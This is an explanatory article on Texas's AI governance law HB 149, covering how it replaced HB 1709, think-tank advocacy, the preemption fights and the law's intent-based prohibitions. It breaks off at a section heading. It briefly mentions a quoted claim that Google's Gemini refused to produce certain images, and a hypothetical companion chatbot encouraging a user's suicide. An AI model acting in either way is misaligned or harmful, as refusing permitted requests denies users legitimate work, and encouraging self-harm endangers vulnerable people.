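# David Dunmoyer on the Narrowed Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (HB 149)

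## How the Texas AI bill was rewritten, and Dunmoyer's part in it

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, or TRAIGA, is a state law on how businesses and government bodies in Texas may build and use artificial intelligence. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. An earlier bill with the same title, House Bill 1709 from December 2024, would have placed a long list of duties on companies whose AI systems help decide who gets a loan, a home or medical treatment. It never reached a committee. In March 2025 its author, the Republican state representative Giovanni Capriglione, filed a much narrower replacement, House Bill 149, which became the law.

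David Dunmoyer testified for HB 149 in both chambers. He works at the Texas Public Policy Foundation (TPPF), a conservative research institute in Austin. During the 2025 session he was campaign director of Better Tech for Tomorrow, TPPF's technology programme, and he later became the institute's associate vice president of campaigns. According to his TPPF biography, he had earlier been chief of staff to the institute's executives and worked for the Republican leadership in Congress.

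In November 2024, a month before Capriglione filed HB 1709, Dunmoyer and his TPPF colleague Zach Whiting published *Promise and Peril* (Whiting and Dunmoyer, 2024). They surveyed what AI is, how different sectors use it and how governments had begun to regulate it, and urged Texas to pass a comprehensive AI law in 2025 without waiting for Congress.

### Two years of study

The Texas Legislature holds regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, which leaves long gaps for preparing bills. Capriglione and a state senator, Tan Parker, started with a modest bill, HB 2060, which Abbott signed on 12 June 2023. It created a seven-member advisory council to study the AI that state agencies develop, buy or use, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Establishes New Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council* (2023). The council's remit did not include private companies. It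 had until 1 December 2024 to report and was dissolved a month later. TPPF counted the law as a win, under the heading *88th Legislative Victory HB 2060 A.I. Advisory Council*.

Private companies' use of AI came under review on 2 April 2024, when the Speaker of the Texas House, Dade Phelan, formed the five-member Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence & Emerging Technologies, chaired by Capriglione, to examine both public and private uses. The committee's *Interim Report to the Eighty-Ninth Texas Legislature* (2024) describes a first hearing on 29 April that lasted five and a half hours. Members heard about military uses, elections, cybersecurity and child pornography, and then heard industry and advocacy witnesses together. Whiting spoke for TPPF at a later hearing, on 1 October.

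Dunmoyer was already defending this slow method in June, when he told KTRH's *Intel Briefing* (2024), a Houston radio programme, that states like California "want to move fast and break things."

The bill grew out of a separate consultation. Capriglione also chaired the legislature's Innovation and Technology Caucus, which had asked for outside recommendations in January 2024. That autumn he emailed a 41-page draft to interested parties and gave them until 18 November to comment, according to Industry Insider's *State Legislator Reveals AI Regulation Bill Draft*. Three days after the deadline he spoke at a TPPF event on AI policy. He filed HB 1709 on 23 December.

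HB 1709 was slightly softer than the draft. It would have required companies to review their systems for harm once a year instead of twice, and it set a higher bar for treating a system as high-risk. Under the draft, a system was high-risk if it was merely a contributing factor in an important decision.

### What HB 1709 would have required

Most of the duties HB 1709 placed on companies concerned "high-risk" AI systems. Capriglione's *H.B. No. 1709* defined a high-risk system as any that is a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision". A consequential decision was one with a material, legal or similarly significant effect on a consumer's access to something important, or on its cost or terms. The bill listed thirteen areas that counted, including education, employment, financial services, housing, insurance, health care and criminal sentencing.

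To be a substantial factor, the system's output had to be part of the decision, be likely to change the result, and weigh more than any other single factor. Because of the last condition, a credit model whose score counted for less than the applicant's income would have been exempt from the duties on high-risk systems. A company that met the federal definition of a small business would have been exempt from both those duties and the bill's bans on certain uses of AI.

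The bill then divided duties between developers, who build a system, and deployers, who use it. Both had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful discrimination against a protected group that arises when a system is in use. Both also had to adopt a written risk management policy before deployment.

Developers had to give their customers a High-Risk Report that described how the system should and should not be used, its known limitations, how well it performed on measures such as accuracy and security, what kind of data went into it, and any foreseeable risk of discrimination. Developers of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, also had to keep detailed records of their training data. A developer who learned that a high-risk system posed a risk of discrimination, unlawful disclosure of personal data, or deceptive manipulation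 had to investigate immediately and inform the attorney general in writing.

Deployers carried the heavier routine burden. Each had to complete an impact assessment every year and again within ninety days of any substantial modification. The assessment documented the harms a system could cause and the steps taken against them, and the deployer had to keep these records for three years after it last used the system. Deployers also had to tell consumers, before or during any interaction, that they were dealing with an AI system, what it was for, whether it might make a consequential decision about them, and what factors it would use to decide. If such a decision harmed someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, that person could appeal it and demand an explanation. A deployer that discovered discrimination had to notify the state and the people affected.

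HB 1709 would have banned some uses outright for both businesses and government, including social scoring (rating people on their behaviour or personal traits) and certain manipulative techniques. The attorney general would have enforced the bill, but a company would have had 30 days to correct a violation before the state could seek a penalty. In the text reproduced in LegiPlex's *Texas House Bill HB1709 Compare Versions* (2025), fines ran from $50,000 to $100,000 for each uncorrected breach of the ordinary duties, and up to $200,000 for a banned use. A new state AI council could also have adopted rules, including standards for ethical AI development.

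Reporters disagreed about the model for Capriglione's bill. Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill* traced it to Colorado's 2024 AI law, while The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* named the European Union's AI Act. The text supports both accounts, since the duties attached to consequential decisions closely follow Colorado's law and the list of banned practices resembles the EU's.

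### Opposition and a new bill

Barely two weeks after HB 1709 was filed, Meyer (2025), in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*, predicted another "furious battle" like the one California had just been through, and reported critics' warnings that the bill would stall American progress in AI. Technology companies called it too broad and too burdensome. Free-market groups joined them, including Americans for Prosperity, a national organisation that campaigns for less regulation. The bill did not advance after its filing, which is the only action listed in FastDemocracy's *HB 1709* (2024).

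Capriglione started again with HB 149, which he filed on 14 March 2025. Pluribus News attributed the overhaul to the criticism from business and free-market groups. The new bill dropped the high-risk category, along with the developers' reports and the deployers' yearly assessments. It focused on government use of AI. For private companies, it kept a short list of prohibited purposes, and for most of these the maker or user of a system is liable only if they intended the prohibited result.

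The House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency, which Capriglione himself chaired, heard the bill on 26 March. Witnesses in Texas register for a bill, against it, or "on" it if they take neither side. The Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2025) for that day lists Dunmoyer and two others as testifying in favour, and one witness, James Czerniawski of Americans for Prosperity, as testifying against. The Texas Association of Business and TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, testified "on" the bill. Their neutral testimony was a real change from the reception of HB 1709, though it fell well short of an endorsement.

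Czerniawski opposed the bill, but in his written testimony, Czerniawski (2025) applauded Capriglione for removing many "onerous and problematic provisions". His remaining objection was to a section on political viewpoint discrimination, which would have limited how social media companies use AI to moderate content. He argued that the section conflicted with *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the US Supreme Court recognised that platforms have editorial discretion, and that Texas would spend public money defending it in court. The version described in the House committee's *Bill Analysis* still included the section, with an added exception for speech that breaks a platform's published terms of service, but the enacted law does not include it.

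Czerniawski, like Dunmoyer, wanted Texas to take a "light touch", which usually means regulation that sets few duties in advance and aims at specific harms. The two men disagreed about whether HB 149 qualified. Czerniawski's examples of a light touch were Utah's programmes for testing AI under relaxed rules and the "right to compute" proposals in Montana and New Hampshire.

The committee sent the bill to the full House on 10 April. The House passed it on 23 April by 146 votes to 3, with one member present and not voting, according to the certificates at the end of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*. Dunmoyer welcomed the vote in *TPPF Celebrates Passage of HB 149 Out of the Texas House* as "the culmination of years of work" by Capriglione and hundreds of stakeholders.

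The bill then went to the Senate Committee on Business and Commerce, which held its hearing on 1 May. Dunmoyer again testified in favour. The *Witness List* (2025) shows no opponents this time. Americans for Prosperity had moved to the neutral column, where its legislative director registered without testifying. TechNet and the Texas Association of Business were there again, with the advocacy group Texas Appleseed and the facial recognition company Clearview AI.

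The committee approved a revised text by 11 votes to 0 on 21 May. Two days later the bill's Senate sponsor, Charles Schwertner, added exemptions for hospital districts and for colleges and universities (TCAI, *Texas Senate approves TRAIGA, the landmark Texas Responsible AI Act*, 2025), and the Senate passed the bill 31 to 0. The House accepted the Senate's changes on 30 May by 121 to 17, with two members present and not voting. There were fourteen more votes against than in April. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Pluribus News that the bill had improved but was still "excessive regulation".

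When Abbott signed the bill, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, and states that ignored it would have risked losing federal money. The moratorium would have been a form of preemption, in which a higher government's law displaces a lower one's. In the message bound with the signed *H.B. No. 149* (2025), Abbott wrote that he was signing because it was unclear what federal law would finally say, and that he would instruct state agencies to protect their federal funding if Congress barred enforcement. Congress left the moratorium out of that year's budget law.

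### Dunmoyer's account of his role

Six months after the signing, Dunmoyer described his part to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site (Adams, 2025, *As Washington Looks for Way to Pass AI Regulation Moratorium*). He said he "worked very closely with a lawmaker who wrote" the act and that "we spent over two years" on it. He mentioned the advisory council, hearings in both chambers and evidence from state agencies on how they used AI. He said there was also a stakeholder process of more than a year for this bill alone, "where we brought in over 250 industry leaders" to build consensus.

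The dates fit, since HB 149 was signed two years after HB 2060 and the caucus requested recommendations about seventeen months before the signing. The figure of 250 is Dunmoyer's own and is harder to check. The closest support for it is the phrase "hundreds of stakeholders" in his April 2025 statement. A head count also doesn't show how much any of those people changed the bill. The clearest evidence of industry's influence is what happened to HB 1709.

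His account to the Daily Signal gives industry the central role. The Texas Tribune reported that Capriglione and Parker also met AI experts and consumer advocates. Kevin Welch, president of the digital rights group EFF-Austin, testified at the select committee's first hearing in 2024.

By his own description, Dunmoyer took part in making HB 149 as well as commenting on it. He therefore has first-hand knowledge of the negotiations, but when he praises the law he is also judging something he worked on, for an institute that had campaigned for a Texas AI law since before the bill existed.

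### The parts of the enacted law

HB 149 requires government agencies to tell consumers when they are interacting with an AI system, and health care providers to tell patients when they use one in treatment. It prohibits anyone from developing or deploying AI that is intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, intended solely to impair constitutional rights, or intended to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. A worse outcome for such a class, known as a disparate impact, does not by itself prove intent to discriminate. The law also prohibits AI for child pornography and unlawful sexual deepfakes, and chatbots that imitate a child in sexual conversations. Government bodies may not use AI for certain kinds of social scoring, or for biometric identification without consent where this would infringe a person's rights. The attorney general enforces these rules, with a complaint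 portal, a 60-day cure period and civil penalties, and individuals cannot sue over violations. The law also creates a seven-member Texas Artificial Intelligence Council and a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test AI systems under supervision while the state suspends some of its rules. It preempts city and county rules on AI, amends the state's biometric and data privacy statutes, and adds AI to the reviews that state agencies must make of their own technology.

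## Why Dunmoyer supported HB 149

Dunmoyer supported HB 149 because he thought it gave companies a short list of clear limits and let them correct mistakes before the state punished them. He also thought Texas had taken the time to write it properly and would have protections in place before harmful uses of AI became hard to undo. He made this case in the spring of 2025, first in his House testimony, which TPPF posted as a video, *TPPF's David Dunmoyer Testifies in support of HB 149* (Dunmoyer, 2025), then in a press release on the House vote, his Senate testimony and a late May interview with the Texas Tribune. He gave most of his reasons in only a sentence or two, with little evidence.

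Dunmoyer's quoted remarks praise HB 149 as a whole. None mentions HB 1709 or the duties that Capriglione removed from it, so they don't show that he welcomed the removal of any particular provision. TPPF's use of the term "gold-standard" doesn't show this either. In June 2024, an unsigned TPPF commentary predicted that Capriglione's consultation, which led to HB 1709, would produce a "gold-standard omnibus bill". Eleven months later, Texas Public Policy Foundation's *state AI policy preemption* (2025), an unsigned memo from the programme Dunmoyer directed, applied "gold-standard" to HB 149 and a companion bill on government AI.

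### Clear rules and a "light touch"

In its 23 April press release, TPPF quoted Dunmoyer calling HB 149 a "responsible, light touch framework that grants businesses clear rules of the road". The argument is that a company wants to know what the state forbids before deciding where to build or sell a product. HB 149 names the forbidden purposes and places few other duties on private companies that don't intend any of them. The press release also listed two other benefits for business, the regulatory sandbox and protection from expensive lawsuits.

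He used the phrase a month before the Senate amended the bill and two months before Abbott signed it, so it describes the House version. The Senate later added exemptions for hospital districts and universities, which made the law lighter for them. Dunmoyer praised the Texas approach again in December 2025, after the signing, but the remarks Adams quoted were about how the bill was prepared, including the consultation with industry leaders, not what it required.

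Other free-market groups rejected the label. The libertarian magazine Reason called a Virginia bill, HB 2094, "similarly heavy-handed" to the revised Texas one, and put the cost of complying with the Virginia bill at nearly $30 million. The comparison is weak because Virginia's bill resembled HB 1709, as Czerniawski had pointed out in his testimony, and HB 149 had already dropped most of what those two bills shared. The research group Texas Policy Research also recommended that lawmakers vote against HB 149 in its *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149*.

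Much of this disagreement comes from different starting points. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) approvingly quotes Kristian Stout's definition of a light-touch approach as "grounded in existing legal doctrines, and focused on harms rather than speculative risks". HB 149 fits this definition fairly well. Its discrimination ban covers only discrimination that state or federal law already prohibits, and its ban on AI for child pornography refers to existing crimes in the penal code. But someone who thinks existing law is enough can reply that Texas then didn't need a new statute with its own penalties and council. Although HB 149 is light compared with HB 1709, it is still more regulation than Texas had before.

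### Do AI companies leave states with heavier rules?

To support his view that clear rules attract business, Dunmoyer pointed to where companies were moving. In the April press release, he said that "we continue to see more AI businesses move to Texas than any other state" while California struggled to give businesses certainty. The Dallas Express reported that he told the Senate committee a week later that in states that had legislated too fast, "we're seeing business leave their states". The press release gave no figures, and the newspaper quoted none from his testimony.

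The closest thing to data is in another unsigned TPPF commentary, published after Congress dropped the moratorium on state AI laws. It reported that 314 corporate headquarters had moved to Texas since 2015, that the technology sector made up 20% of the state's economy in 2022, compared with 10% of California's, and that Texas led the country in population growth. The headquarters figure covers every industry, and most of that period came before Texas had any AI bill. Taxes, land, energy and housing costs could explain these numbers just as well as technology policy. Czerniawski, who opposed HB 149, also thought Texas was good at attracting technology investment, which he credited to the state's general business climate.

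Timing is also a problem, because the laws TPPF most often cited as warnings were not in force when Dunmoyer spoke. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed California's SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models, in September 2024. Meyer recalled that veto when HB 1709 was filed. Colorado's act was not due to take effect until 2026. Companies might still have moved because they expected heavy rules, but showing that would require naming the companies and their reasons.

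Glenn Hamer of the Texas Association of Business told the Senate committee that Texas was already becoming a world leader in AI. The Dallas Express set his remark beside three investment programmes of about $500 billion each: Apple's, Nvidia's, and the Stargate data centre project led by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. Those totals are for the whole country, and Texas receives a share. Apple announced its plans in February 2025, when Capriglione's AI bill was still HB 1709, so the prospect of a burdensome Texas law evidently did not deter the company.

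California remained the industry's centre. *'We have no peers'* quoted Newsom as saying in September 2025, "We dominate in artificial intelligence. We have no peers." A governor's boast is poor evidence, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia all had their headquarters in his state that year. Texas could lead in relocations and still have far fewer AI companies overall, so Newsom's claim and Dunmoyer's could both be true. However, Dunmoyer did not show that AI rules caused the moves. It is reasonable to think that costly duties discourage some companies, especially small ones, but that is not enough to support the claim, in his case for HB 149, that a migration was already under way.

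### Compliance before punishment, and boundaries around outcomes

Dunmoyer told The Texas Tribune that the bill "seeks an environment of compliance rather than punishment" and addresses companies' fear of being penalised for trying something new. The bill does this mainly through a cure period, which gives a company 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. The reasoning is that a state usually wants the harmful practice to stop more than it wants the fine, and that a company is more likely to report and repair a fault if doing so won't ruin it.

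Dunmoyer supported this claim by saying that the bill "provides what the industry has asked for". That is good evidence that companies like the arrangement, but not that it makes them comply. The law's first months provide little evidence on compliance either. *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026) found that by June 2026 no one had sued under the act and the state had imposed no penalties, which would be true under either widespread compliance or an absence of enforcement.

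He also said HB 149 focuses on outcomes, sets firm limits on the uses of AI and makes those uses more transparent. TPPF's May memo explains that "outcomes-based" means Texas would prohibit systems built with the sole intent of producing certain results, such as child sexual abuse material or violations of constitutional rights, instead of requiring tests or licences before a system is released.

"Outcomes" is a confusing word here because most of the prohibitions on private companies in the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) depend on intent. If a landlord's screening software turns away disabled applicants far more often than others, but nobody meant it to, the outcome is bad but doesn't violate the act's discrimination ban. Anton Dahbura, an AI researcher at Johns Hopkins University, used the word in its ordinary sense in the same Tribune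 article when he suggested holding people accountable for harm or illegal acts whatever tools they used. Dunmoyer's argument makes more sense, and describes HB 149 accurately, when read as a preference for banning specific purposes over supervising how companies develop their systems.

### Slow drafting and early guardrails

Dunmoyer's most consistent argument was that states should not legislate too fast. He made this complaint about California in June 2024 and repeated it almost word for word eleven months later, when he told the Senate about states that had done so. TPPF made the argument more fully in its 2024 commentary, saying that the gaps between sessions let Texas lawmakers study a technology and compare ways of regulating it, and so get things "right rather than first".

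Dunmoyer's 2024 complaint about California was also political. He told KTRH that the state was regulating diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility into AI systems, and he blamed "woke-AI" for Google's Gemini refusing to produce images of white people. He said Texas would promote training data that was "reflective of truth". HB 149 contains no such requirement, and he does not raise the subject in his quoted remarks on the bill.

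Dunmoyer's argument about pace has some merit. Texas held hearings and circulated a draft before it legislated, and HB 149 faced far less opposition than its predecessor. But the same process had first produced HB 1709, which industry rejected within weeks. Capriglione filed the replacement less than three months later, and it passed the House in under six weeks. He may have learned from the study period what to cut. HB 149 may also have succeeded mainly because it required less of companies, in which case the two years of preparation mattered less than Dunmoyer believed.

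TPPF had also changed its tone about who should be consulted. In its 2024 commentary, it valued long hearings partly because legislators could hear from real experts instead of "industry advocates who spew hollow platitudes". By December 2025, Dunmoyer was citing the number of industry leaders involved as one of the bill's strengths.

Dunmoyer also argued for acting early. He told the Tribune that the bill was about "getting AI policy right before the whole horse is out of the barn". Once a harmful practice is built into products and government offices, people depend on it and it becomes expensive to remove. Dunmoyer gave no example, but Kevin Welch of EFF-Austin, who criticised the bill's enforcement, agreed that the bill dealt with "real harms and not hypothetical sci-fi scenarios". Reason wanted enforcement tied to actual consumer harm, which would mean waiting longer to act.

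Acting early is in tension with drafting slowly, and Dunmoyer never said how much delay would be too much. The case for early guardrails would have supported HB 1709, which had many more of them, just as well as HB 149. His arguments about clear rules and compliance, by contrast, favour a narrow bill.

### Texas or Congress

These arguments assume that a state should regulate AI at all. Whiting and Dunmoyer had argued in 2024 that it should, and found industry's complaint about a "patchwork" of differing state laws unpersuasive. In a June 2024 commentary, TPPF argued that the last substantial national laws on technology dated from the 1990s, so a state that waited for Congress might wait a long time.

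The proposed federal moratorium tested this position. In its May 2025 memo, TPPF did not reject the idea outright but asked for a "more tailored approach" that would apply to states like California but not to those, like Texas, whose laws matched the White House's aims. This is hard to defend as a principle of federalism, since a state's authority would depend on whether Washington liked its policy. After the moratorium failed, TPPF took a more defensible position, calling for national standards that left states free to regulate and quoting Justice Louis Brandeis's remark that a state may "serve as a laboratory" for the rest of the country. It also conceded that AI companies had a "well-grounded" complaint about complying with dozens of sets of rules, a departure from what Whiting and Dunmoyer had written. Both of these later documents are unsigned, so they are better evidence of the institute's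 position than of Dunmoyer's.

The case for preemption starts from the fact that an AI system is usually the same product in every state. Illinois wants companies to disclose every AI interaction, while Maine requires disclosure only where someone might be deceived, according to Texas Policy Research's *Texas AI Regulation and the Case for Federal Preemption*. A company must either build for each state or follow the strictest rule everywhere. If it follows the strictest rule, the strictest large state governs people who never voted for its legislators. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, thinks states that deliberately impose their will on others in this way should be held accountable. George P. Bush, a former Texas land commissioner, urged fellow conservatives to treat AI as the exception to their usual preference for state power.

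The problem of conflicting state rules looks smaller when you count the laws. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) found that states had signed 219 AI bills that year, many of them in Republican states. It also cited former White House adviser Dean Ball's view that only a few dozen of the more than 1,000 bills proposed were substantive regulation. That is a fair answer to claims of a thousand conflicting rules, but one demanding law in California could still determine what companies do nationwide. HB 149 itself applies to any company whose product Texans use, wherever the company is based. It also preempts city and county rules on AI, so Texas legislators accepted the case for uniformity within the state.

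Abbott was less committed to state action than TPPF, since he had signed HB 149 with an instruction to agencies to protect their federal funding. The moratorium put money from a federal broadband programme at risk, and GovTech reported that Texas had been allocated $3.3 billion from it. The attorney general, who enforces HB 149, is elected separately, so it is unclear how far the governor's instruction would have reached. The question no longer mattered after the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium, a defeat the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described as a "dramatic collapse".

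The dispute returned that winter and split Texas Republicans. US Senator Ted Cruz was trying to attach preemption to a defence bill. In November, sixteen Texas state senators led by Angela Paxton, nine Republicans and seven Democrats, wrote to Cruz and his fellow senator John Cornyn, The Texas Tribune reported. They asked them to reject preemption and offered HB 149 as a model of responsible oversight. Texas Policy Research published *Why Texas Should Welcome a Federal Pause on State AI Laws* to rebut that argument. President Trump announced an executive order against state AI laws on 8 December and signed it three days later. It directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Dunmoyer's interview with the Daily Signal appeared the day after the announcement, in an article largely about the coming order. The article doesn't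 quote any opinion from him on the order.

In 2026 the debate returned to Congress. The administration published a legislative framework in March, which Truth on the Market welcomed but found short on detail. Americans for Prosperity, which had testified against HB 149 in the Texas House, organised a coalition letter asking for temporary preemption of certain state laws, according to Alliance for the Future's *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption*. TPPF had made a similar request in May 2025, though it and Americans for Prosperity would probably disagree about whether Texas's law should be preempted.

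By June several bills were competing, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). One, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would create a single national standard while compromising on how much state law it displaced and for how long. Another, from Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, would have a federal AI centre develop voluntary best practices and, as the Washington Legal Foundation reads it, would displace state AI laws by implication. On that reading, HB 149 would be displaced along with California's laws, the result TPPF had objected to a year earlier. The matter was still in dispute in September 2026, when the Texas congressman Jodey Arrington argued that the country should err on the side of innovation to beat China. A former chief executive of the jobs site Indeed called that argument false, Foxhall and Dey (2026) report in *U.S. should err on the side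 of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says*.

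## The dropped high-risk rules and the narrower prohibitions

Before Capriglione filed either bill, Whiting and Dunmoyer wrote in *Promise and Peril* that any Texas AI bill should be the strongest consumer protection bill in the country. They recommended a risk-based approach, in which duties increase with the likelihood and severity of the harm a system could cause. General-purpose systems such as ChatGPT would need minimum safeguards, heavier duties would apply to high-risk systems, and Texas would ban a few uses.

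Developers would tell customers how to use their high-risk systems and provide a central way to report harms. Deployers would run a risk management programme, carry out impact assessments, notify consumers and let them appeal. Whiting and Dunmoyer also wanted audits, ideally by outside firms.

They didn't want Texas to copy other governments' laws wholesale. They treated the EU's AI Act and Colorado's law as useful case studies but wrote that doing so was "not an endorsement". They thought the EU and California's SB 1047 went too far in demanding disclosures and reports before a company trained a system or put it on the market. They also cited Anthropic, an AI company that had asked California to punish bad outcomes instead of policing companies before any harm occurred. But an impact assessment is also a duty that applies before harm, so their paper drew on both approaches and left lawmakers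 to decide the balance.

Capriglione's HB 1709 included most of what they had recommended for high-risk systems. HB 149 left most of it out.

| Subject | 2024 paper | HB 1709 | HB 149 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | Minimum safeguards | Records of generative AI training data | No specific duties |
| Impact assessments | Yes, by deployers | Yes, every year | None |
| Risk management policy | Yes, by deployers | Yes, by developers and deployers | None required |
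| Notice that AI is in use | To anyone dealing with an AI system | To consumers dealing with a high-risk system | From government agencies and health care providers |
| Appeals | Yes, to a human | For harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | None |
| Manipulation | Ban on circumventing free will | Ban covering purpose or effect | Ban on intentionally encouraging self-harm, violence or crime |
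| Social scoring | Ban | Ban for businesses and government | Ban for government only |
| Identifying people from scraped images | Ban on untargeted facial recognition | Ban | Limits on government only |
| Inferring traits from biometric data | Ban | Ban for sensitive traits | No ban |
| Child sexual abuse material | Ban | Ban on systems capable of producing it | Ban on systems built solely for it |

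HB 1709 was close to Whiting and Dunmoyer's recommendations, but their paper doesn't show that they would have accepted all of its details. They did not say how often companies should repeat an assessment, or settle which decisions should count as high-risk.

### What the enacted law prohibits

HB 1709 exempted small businesses, but the final text of HB 149 does not. Its prohibitions vary in whom they cover and what kind of intent the state must prove.

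**Manipulation.** No one may develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" someone to commit self-harm, hurt another person or commit a crime. The provision lists no exceptions. If a companion chatbot encourages a depressed user to attempt suicide, its maker has broken this rule only if the maker intended the system to encourage such acts. HB 1709 would have covered manipulative techniques with either a harmful purpose or a harmful effect.

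The act prohibits developing or deploying AI with the "sole intent" of impairing a person's rights under the US Constitution. Proving sole intent is very hard, because a second genuine purpose, such as saving money, could defeat the case. Most constitutional rights also restrain governments, not private companies, and the section expressly creates no new rights.

**Unlawful discrimination.** No one may develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate against a protected class in violation of existing state or federal law. Protected characteristics include race, colour, national origin, sex, age, religion and disability. Insurers and the developers of the systems they use are exempt when the insurers provide insurance services, if other statutes on unfair practices already cover them. A federally insured bank complies automatically if it follows all state and federal banking laws.

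**Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material.** HB 149 bans developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing or distributing child pornography or unlawful sexual deepfakes. The ban does not cover a general image generator that some users abuse, whereas HB 1709's words "capable of producing" could have covered almost any image generator. A separate rule prohibits intentionally developing or distributing a chatbot that describes sexual conduct while imitating a child. The state does not have to show that this was the chatbot's only purpose.

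The ban on social scoring applies only to government bodies, except hospital districts and public universities. A covered agency may not use AI to score people on social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score could lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or a violation of rights. The intent test here is easier to meet because the agency must intend to assign the score but need not intend the harm. A private landlord or retailer may still score people this way, subject to other laws.

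**Biometric identification.** Government bodies, with the same exclusions, may not develop or deploy AI to identify a specific person from biometric data, or from images gathered online, without consent. The ban applies only if gathering the material would infringe the person's legal rights. The definition of biometric data leaves out photographs, recordings and any data generated from them, a large exception because facial recognition usually starts with a photograph. Private companies remain subject to the state's older biometric privacy statute, and violating that statute now also violates HB 149.

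### Who must disclose AI use

A government agency must tell consumers by the start of an interaction that they are dealing with an AI system, even if that would be obvious. The notice must use plain language but can be behind a link. Health care providers must give patients or their representatives this notice by the day treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The exemption for universities is tied to the term "governmental entity", but this rule uses the undefined term "governmental agency", so it is unclear whether a public university must disclose that its chatbot is AI.

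Other private businesses have no such duty towards customers or employees, as Fisher Phillips' *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be Texas* points out. A bank, for example, can put a chatbot on its website without telling users that it is AI. In 2024, Whiting and Dunmoyer had written that "Texans deserve to know when they are interacting with AI, full stop." They considered notice the minimum and preferred to also obtain the user's consent. Dunmoyer later told The Texas Tribune that HB 149 increased transparency. It does so in government and medicine, which is much less than he had asked for.

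### Why unequal results don't prove discrimination

Discrimination law generally distinguishes disparate impact from deliberate discrimination. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), a technical comparison of legal tests for biased lending, disparate impact has been the cornerstone of American fair lending law for decades.

HB 149 prohibits discrimination only when it is deliberate, and a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to prove that. The reasoning is that a statistical gap between groups doesn't show why it arose. A company might have wanted to exclude a group, or its software might have learned from old records that reflected someone else's prejudice. Under the "by itself" wording, the attorney general can still use a statistical gap alongside other evidence, such as emails in which managers discuss excluding the group.

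This clause applies only "for purposes of this section", and individuals cannot sue under the act. People who could bring a disparate impact claim under another law before HB 149 can still bring it. Some lawyers have read the clause too broadly. Littler's *Texas Joins Fray and Enacts AI Legislation* says that the act "expressly eliminates disparate impact as a viable theory of discrimination in the AI context". Business Law Today's *Texas Enters the AI Sandbox with TRAIGA*, in its advice to trial lawyers, says that claimants must now prove deliberate intent.

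Federal policy is the greater threat to those claims. K&L Gates' *Pared Back Version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) notes that the Texas rule is consistent with Executive Order 14281, President Trump's order targeting disparate impact liability. If federal agencies stop pursuing disparate impact cases, HB 149 provides no state replacement.

### A hiring tool that rejects older applicants

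Suppose a large Texas retailer buys software to screen job applications. The software passes 60 of every 100 applicants under 40, but only 30 of every 100 older ones. Nobody intended this difference. The software learned from the retailer's past hires, who were mostly recent graduates, and it gives lower scores to people with long careers.

The older group's pass rate is half the younger group's. Under the "four-fifths rule", a ratio below 80% is a warning sign. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) traces the rule to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VII doesn't cover age, but the same check is useful here.

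Under HB 1709, the software would probably have been high-risk, since its score determines which applicants are considered further. The developer should have warned the retailer about any foreseeable discrimination in its High-Risk Report, and the yearly impact assessment should have led someone to compare the pass rates. The retailer would have been liable if it failed to take reasonable care, even if it didn't intend to discriminate. If it found unlawful discrimination, it would have had to notify the state and the affected applicants.

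HB 1709 also had gaps. It listed employment among its consequential decisions, but its definition of "consumer" excluded anyone acting in an employment context, so the retailer could have argued that job applicants weren't covered. K&L Gates evidently thought they were, since it lists employers' impact assessments among the duties HB 149 removed. A retailer that built the software for its own use would not have needed an assessment. A rejected applicant could have appealed only by showing harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and missing out on a job might not qualify.

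Whiting and Dunmoyer's proposals would have led to a similar result if lawmakers had treated hiring as high-risk, as Colorado did. The retailer would have had to assess the tool, tell applicants about it, offer an appeal and keep a process for reporting harm. An outside audit might have found the gap even if the retailer had not looked for it. Whiting and Dunmoyer did not say whether an unintended gap should be a violation, but they suggested presuming that a company had taken reasonable care if it followed certain standards. That presumption makes more sense in a law about carelessness than in one about intent.

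Under HB 149, the retailer does not have to test the tool, tell applicants about it or hear an appeal. The attorney general could win only by proving that the retailer or the developer meant to discriminate unlawfully, and the pass rates alone would not prove that intent.

A retailer that discovers the gap and keeps using the software because it is fast is a harder case. HB 149 doesn't define intent. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. If Texas courts applied that test, this retailer would probably not be liable under HB 149 either.

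Older job applicants might have little recourse under other laws. Federal appeals courts held in *Villarreal v. R.J. Reynolds* (2016) and *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019) that outside job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute, though neither ruling binds courts in Texas. This limit would have mattered under HB 1709 too, because that bill covered only discrimination that was already unlawful. The assessments it required might have revealed a disparity affecting older applicants, but they would not have made it illegal.

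### Burdens on developers and speech

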